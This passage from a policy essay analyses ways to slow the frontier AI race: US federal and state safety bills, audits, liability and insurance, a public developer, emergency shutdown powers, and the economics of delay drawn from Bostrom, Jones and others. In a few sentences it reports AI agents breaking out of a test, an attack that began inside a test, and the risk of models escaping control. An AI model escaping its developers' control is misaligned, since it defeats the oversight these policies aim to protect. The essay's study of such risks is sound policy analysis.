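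New York's RAISE Act has similar thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits that ban. Developers in both states can build as fast as they like and release a model without approval.

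Illinois also has a frontier safety law. Saxena reported that Representative Lori Trahan's office listed it, along with California's and New York's, among the laws the June draft would have made federal.

Reporting takes a developer little time, so these laws barely change what it gains by hurrying. They could still support a slowdown if they let rivals see one another's progress, but California receives the summaries about internal models in confidence, so rivals don't see them.

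Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the main federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, credits them with seven weeks of real work since the draft. A developer's duties under the bill would grow with its size, measured over the previous three years.

| | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
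|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework, report every three months on risks from internal models, and hire an auditor each year to check that it follows its own framework |
| Very large developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | All of these, plus a licensed organisation that judges at least every six months whether the framework is good enough |

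The revenue threshold is low enough to cover a well-funded laboratory that has few customers and so would escape California's heavier duties. Every frontier developer would also have to report critical incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Most violations could cost up to $1 million a day, or about half a percent of Anthropic's recent daily revenue.

Under the July text, a framework would be good enough if it ensured that a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose because developers expect enormous benefits. If a model's anticipated benefits were worth $1 trillion, a 5% chance of a $10 trillion disaster would pass, since the expected loss would be $500 billion. The text also does not oblige a developer to take the assessor's advice. The developer would have to describe within 14 days what it intended to do, and the assessor would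 then give an opinion on whether that was adequate. Regulations could add a duty to act.

These assessments would start late. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the Commerce Department would have until 28 August 2027 to write rules for licensing assessors. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed assessor within a year of the first licence. If issuing that licence took another six months, the first assessment might not arrive until August 2029, 30 months after the bill was signed. At METR's faster rate, time horizons would have doubled seven times by then.

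But the July text does not delay its ban on new state duties in the same areas. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date and asked the sponsors to make sure state laws stayed in force until their federal replacements were ready.

Trahan has since reworked the bill. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would keep stricter state laws, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. The audits would give a regulator the kind of evidence that METR could get from Anthropic only by invitation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that she published a summary on 19 November but had not published the bill text a week later.

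On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, create fines and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and let states go further. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before 3 January 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced.

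Audits are most likely to fail because the auditor wants to be hired again. The FRONTIER Act would forbid auditors from holding a financial interest in the developer or accepting a fee that depends on the result, but the developer would still choose them. The Act would also protect licensed assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone. Few firms would want the work without that protection, but it gives them less to lose from a careless report, although the department could still revoke their licence.

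### Liability and insurance

Liability makes developers pay for harm they cause by rushing, so they take more of the risk to others into account. Gan calculates that taking all of that risk into account would more than halve the chance of catastrophe. Courts already apply negligence law to AI companies, and the Senate's draft would add an explicit duty of care. Liability requires no new agency, though a difficult case can take years.

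Liability works badly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and its next model has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $10 billion, or 1% of its value. Liability therefore gives it reason to account for only a tenth of the expected damage, and for even less if the disaster would leave no courts to sue in.

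Compulsory insurance could make the developer pay some of that cost sooner, through a yearly premium. An insurer could raise the premium or refuse cover if the developer cut its tests short. Trout lists other things insurers do to reduce losses, such as monitoring their customers, paying for safety research and lobbying for stricter rules. In some industries, however, insurers have made matters worse. Insured companies may take less care because someone else will pay, and insurers competing for customers have set premiums too low or settled for superficial checks.

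Trout concludes that a broad requirement to carry insurance would probably do little. He recommends a narrow one that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages the main developers to form a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which its customers own. Members of a mutual pay for one another's disasters, so they have reason to insist on one another's safety. American nuclear operators similarly all contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. Trout would also bar "pure captives", insurers that a company owns to insure itself. He works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund his research.

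The insurer would have to set a price without any record of past catastrophes. A competing developer would have to let the insurer inspect unreleased models. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together hold less than $1 trillion in capital, so no policy could cover the $10 trillion disaster in the example.

### Fewer developers, or a public one

A government could also reduce the number of developers in the race. In Gan's model, two developers race more slowly and more safely than three. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and new capability. In the invented example above, the chance of disaster also rises with the number of firms, from 33% when two firms share the ten units of computing power to 55% when five do.

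Competition authorities could allow mergers they would normally block, or a licensing law could keep new companies out. Customers would pay more, and two companies would hold a lot of power over a technology everyone uses. Jayapal's plan would do almost the reverse by forbidding companies to own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. That would weaken the largest companies but could also make it easier for others to join the race.

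In the economists' model, a public project can make private developers more cautious if the government designs it for safety rather than speed. In the earlier example of two evenly matched firms, winning was worth −50 to a company and losing −100, so winning left it 50 better off than losing. Suppose its rival were instead a public project with a 30% chance of doom rather than 50%. Because doom is worth −200 to everyone, losing would then be worth −60, and winning would leave the company only 10 better off. If the public project could reduce the risk to 20%, losing would be worth −40, and the company would prefer losing to winning.

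The company has to believe that the project is safer, and the project has to have a real chance of winning. The project would need computing power on the scale of a frontier developer's and hundreds of researchers hired from the companies. That would take years. The University of Chicago says that Switzerland is pursuing a similar model.

In the United States, the most likely failure is political. A president who sees AI as a contest would probably tell the project to win it, which would make the project one more competitor, with the largest budget.

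### Emergency powers

A government can use an emergency power to stop a particular model quickly, if legislators have decided in advance who may give the order and on what evidence. Such a power does little to slow the race between developers in ordinary times.

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending danger of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An order could stop training and internal use as well as sales, and by default it would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's output.

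A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within the first 10 days, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. The developer could ask a court to overturn an order only after a final order, unless it was arguing that the law itself was unconstitutional. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day. That is only about 5% of Anthropic's recent daily revenue, but executives who wilfully broke the order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

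Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed a similar power for the Department of Homeland Security. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, under rules due 90 days after the law passed. Companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill is still in committee, and Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends.

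The bill's two sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but it might not have covered that attack. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill deals with systems that a company offers to others and with incidents outside structured tests, while the attack involved an unreleased model and began inside a test. The bill also covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, that could leave out a new model in its first year. The FRONTIER Act does not have the gap for unreleased models, since it covers internal use and counts loss of control over a model as a critical incident.

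California may act sooner. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. On 16 November 2026 his administration proposed letting state officials halt a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The developer could challenge the order in court, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. The legislature would first have to create this power, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

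These powers all depend on officials recognising a danger in time, so they work better alongside mandatory reports and staff who already know the models. An official who waits for compelling evidence of imminent harm may get it only after a model has escaped. A trigger tied to a measurement, such as research moving three times as fast as a year before, would take effect earlier, but it would invite disputes like the one between Anthropic and METR over the company's early-warning threshold.

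The companies would prefer a narrow trigger. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. There is a reasonable case for a narrow trigger, because an official with broad power to halt AI could use it to punish a company, much as the Trump administration punished Anthropic by labelling it a supply-chain risk.

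### The instruments compared

The set-up times below are rough estimates, counted from the day a law passes.

| Instrument | Effect on the gain from hurrying | Staff and measurement | Time to set up | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training computation or research pace | Removes most of it | Counts of computation, or inspectors inside companies for a limit on research | Months for computation, a year or more for research | Better methods get round the limit, or it also cuts safety work |
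| Permission based on a safety case | Large if it covers internal use, small if it covers only releases | About a hundred specialists, and tests that don't yet exist | Two to five years | The regulator approves what it cannot judge |
| Disclosure and audits | Small | Independent auditors and officials who read their reports | One year for reports, two or more for full assessments | Findings stay secret or nobody acts on them |
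| Liability and compulsory insurance | Moderate for ordinary harm, small for catastrophes | Courts, and an insurer that can price the risk | None for existing liability law, one to three years for insurance | The damage exceeds what anyone can pay |
| Fewer developers or a public project | Moderate, if those that remain are careful | Competition authorities, or hundreds of researchers | Several years | Power becomes concentrated, or the public project joins the race |
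| Emergency powers | Small until a government uses them | Officials who can judge a danger within days | Three to six months | The order comes too late, or the government abuses it |

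## Is a slower pace worth its cost?

All these instruments would delay the benefits of better AI along with its dangers. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the fullest case that the lost benefits matter, although his earlier work did much to make people worry about superintelligence. He notes that disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day, or 62 million a year. Advanced AI might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the common comparison. The surgery may kill the patient at once, but the patient will die of the disease without it. Waiting for a better surgeon makes sense only if the patient is likely to live that long.

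Delay could also make people poorer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. If the faster growth started a year later, people would be about 7% poorer in every later year.

These figures are close to the largest losses a delay could cause. Hospitals and companies would keep the models they already have, and Bostrom concedes that new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world. People who are old, ill or poor would lose the most from a later breakthrough, while healthy young people can wait with less risk. The leading companies might benefit from a delay, if critics are right that slowdowns protect them.

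### Danger per month and danger per step

Some of the danger from AI lasts as long as a capable model is in use, because at any time a criminal might misuse it, a spy might steal it, or it might escape its developer's control. Gan calls this state hazard. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. The distinction comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as Binder (2021) notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

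A pause in training can give safety research time to make the next model less dangerous, but the models already in use still pose a risk during the pause. Suppose those models carry a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each month, and training the next one would carry a 10% chance today. If safety research lowers that 10% by 3% of its current value every month, the first month of delay removes 0.3 percentage points of risk and adds 0.2. After about 13 months, the risk from training the next model is down to 6.7%, and another month would add as much risk as it removed. The whole delay lowers the total chance of catastrophe only from 10% to about 9.1%. If the models in use carried a 0.4% chance each month, even the first month of delay would increase the total risk.

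If safety research reduced the monthly danger just as quickly, each extra month would lower the total danger, but by less than the month before. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, all the danger depends on how far existing models are ahead of safety, but a pause can still help because safety catches up in the meantime.

The monthly danger is a reason not to delay only if the next step would end or reduce it. Gan assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists, because such an AI, if still under control, could help make its successors safe. If a stronger model instead increased the monthly danger, delay would postpone that increase too. A developer can also reduce the monthly danger by restricting its existing models, as OpenAI did in September when it stopped using its most capable ones internally, but it loses their benefits while the restriction lasts.

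### How much safer must delay make things?

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a catastrophe destroys everything at stake, and that a delay would cost 3% of its value. Without the delay, people can expect to keep 90% of the value. With it, they can expect 97% multiplied by the new chance of avoiding catastrophe. The two are equal when that chance is 0.90/0.97, or 0.928, so the delay pays only if it brings the risk below about 7.2%. More generally, if *p* is the risk without a delay and *c* is the share of value that the delay costs, the delay pays only if it lowers the risk below

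1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*).

| Risk without delay | Delay costs 1% | Delay costs 3% | Delay costs 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | Never pays | Never pays |
| 5% | 4.0% | 2.1% | Never pays |
| 10% | 9.1% | 7.2% | Breaks even at zero risk |
| 30% | 29.3% | 27.8% | 22.2% |

A delay that loses 3% of AI's potential benefits is worthwhile only if it removes more than half of a 5% risk of catastrophe, or about a fourteenth of a 30% risk. People who put the risk at 30% can therefore favour the delay with little confidence in safety research. If the risk is only 2%, the delay is not worthwhile even if it would make AI perfectly safe.

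The loss from a delay depends on whose interests are counted. A company that discounts its profits at 3% a year, as Gan's developers do, loses about 3% of their value by waiting a year. For people alive today, the loss may be smaller. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population each year, so less than 1% of people would die during a year's delay, even if AI could have prevented every death. Someone who also counts the generations that might live over the next million years would consider the loss from a year's delay negligible, and would accept it for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction.

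Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. So two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to slow down.

### What the economic models recommend

Jones asks how long people should run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of human extinction. Americans value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption, so the risk from another year of the AI is as bad for them as losing 6% of their consumption. They gain 10%, so they should run it. As they get richer, they value life more relative to further consumption. They should stop when they value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption, because the risk then cancels out the 10% gain.

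How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks. If each doubling of income always adds the same amount to people's well-being, they should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a more cautious assumption that economists often use, there is a limit to how much well-being wealth can provide. People should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, they should not start at all under either assumption.

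Better medicine makes a larger risk acceptable. In another version of the model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. Under the more cautious assumption, it should accept a risk of at most 4.9% in return for faster growth alone, but up to 29% if the AI also halves the death rate. Unlike extra consumption, longer lives do not lose their appeal, and they directly offset the chance of an early death.

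This calculation is more useful for deciding whether to use a dangerous AI than when to use it. Jones leaves out investment in safety and acknowledges that it may be best to wait while such investment lowers the risk. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses. After he corrected a coding error in August 2025, a pause was the best choice in some cases under the extended model. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though many people think extinction is much worse.

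Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries will be unable to give it up. In their example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. It would do damage worth one to five times the output of each industry using the technology, and half of those industries could not switch back.

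If the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, it falls to about 8% after 20 years without one. Society should therefore adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least harm, and add the others as it becomes more confident. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because a more powerful technology can do more damage, and because faster growth makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay sacrifices relatively little. Left alone, companies adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

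The result depends on being able to learn about the danger just by waiting, since Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster arrives at the same rate however many industries use the technology. Gans (2024) reaches a different conclusion when regulators learn about harms mainly from real use, because faster adoption then reveals problems sooner. This is especially helpful if people can reverse the adoption. The argument for faster adoption seems more plausible for a medical chatbot that makes mistakes than for a model that might escape, since a reversible trial would teach regulators much about the chatbot but might reveal the other model's danger too late.

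Acemoglu and Lensman also study the use of AI across the economy, not the race to build stronger models. A government could follow their advice and keep AI out of schools and courts for decades while developers kept training models at full speed. The country would lose many of AI's benefits without reducing the danger from the models being developed inside the companies.

### Bostrom's waiting times

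Bostrom comes closest to asking how long a developer should wait. He starts by comparing launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching now would then lengthen their lives on average, unless the chance that AI killed everyone was above 97%.

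Waiting is often better if it makes the launch safer. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, in the version that values all future years equally.

| Safety research cuts the risk each year by | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
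| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when safety research is very fast, because researchers soon finish most of the work. It is also usually short when the research is very slow, because people would die during a wait that added little safety. The best wait is longest when research moves at a speed between these two.

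These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait in this table is eight months. It rises to 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3% a year, but drops to zero if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good. If, in addition, people value extra years of life less the more they already have, the best wait is 1.1 years.

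The death rate matters even more. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives them an average of 40 more years to live, but the current rate is about 0.75%. Most people are young enough that their deaths are still decades away, so fewer would die during a short delay than he assumes. Using the current rate in his formula lengthens the eight-month wait to about 11 years, or somewhat less because people's death rates rise as they age.

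Bostrom also thinks delay is worth more at some stages than at others. Before anyone has built a superintelligent system, researchers can only study weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test it in confinement and use it to help with safety work, so he expects rapid progress at first and then diminishing returns. For many of the risks he considers, he favors an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use.

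This advice assumes that the developer can pause before release. In a close race, a developer that rushes to build the system may find its rivals right behind it when it needs to pause. Bostrom acknowledges that present leads are only a few months. His plan also requires the system to be safe to build and study before release, which is less certain since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July. If training itself is dangerous, part of the pause has to come earlier.

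In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls such a position abhorrent in present circumstances. Many of the paper's numbers do favour a rush, but Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today and says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. His argument rests on the deaths of existing people, so it does little to answer someone who mainly fears the loss of all future generations.

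### Do people use the time they gain?

All the models that favour waiting assume that the extra time is useful. In Gan's model, half of the usual safety learning happens even when no computing power is devoted to it. If nobody learned anything during a delay, the next step would be just as dangerous, and people would have faced the monthly danger for longer. Scientists and governments have tried to gain time for safety before, with mixed results.

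| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Open letter on AI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop the work | The scientists themselves, with support from their funders | The US government, for projects it paid for | The developers, or governments with new laws |
| Money that depended on it | Research grants, and hardly any business | Grants for about twenty projects | Billions of dollars in private investment |
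| What people built in the interval | Safety levels for different kinds of experiment | A long risk study and a review procedure | Company promises and the start of a British testing body |
| What lasted | Federal guidelines, with many revisions | The review procedure, until the government moved to replace it | The British body, and some of the company policies in weaker form |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone a few kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and matched each kind of experiment to a level of precaution. For riskier work, they wanted sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive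 outside the lab.

The plan agreed at the Asilomar meeting let most recombinant DNA research resume after a pause of about seven months. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the American work, turned the plan into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as experiments showed less danger than people had feared. It helped that the scientists had no investors to answer to at the time of the meeting. Genentech, the first company to build a large business on the technique, was founded more than a year later.

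Gain-of-function research can make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier to spread among mammals. It could only ask privately funded researchers to pause such work. An advisory board spent much of the pause weighing the risks. In December 2017, the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects and ended the pause.

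The government took 38 months to produce a procedure that covered only a handful of projects in its first years. In May 2025 Trump suspended funding for dangerous research of this kind again and ordered a new policy. A pause can therefore last for years without settling the underlying dispute. But this one did create a new review, and the downside was small because few projects had to stop.

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked every developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts. If developers did not pause quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading developer announced a pause. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched xAI that July.

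Some useful work followed anyway. Seven companies made safety promises to the White House in July, and Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy just before the six months were up. The letter may have encouraged them, but it is hard to say how much, because ChatGPT had already alarmed governments. Bostrom warns that people who call for a pause may lose credibility if nobody listens and no disaster follows. That does not seem to have happened here, since three years later many employees of the same companies were asking for ways to slow down.

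AI has two of the features that helped in 1974. A small number of organisations do the most advanced work, and some of the people doing it have raised the alarm. But unlike in 1974, a lot of money is at stake. Developers have signed huge computing contracts, and their employees and investors would lose a great deal from a long pause. Governments also lack the power over AI that they had over virus research, because they don't pay for most frontier training. They could use their control over computing hardware instead, though no single government controls all the chips and data centres.

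OpenAI and Anthropic used their short pauses in 2026 to fix security weaknesses. Like the scientists at Asilomar, they had specific problems to fix. A longer pause to make superintelligence safe would be harder to use well, because researchers do not yet agree on what work the pause would need to complete or which tests would show it was done. Without agreed tests, commercial pressure could end the pause too early, or public fear could prolong it well after it had stopped doing any good.
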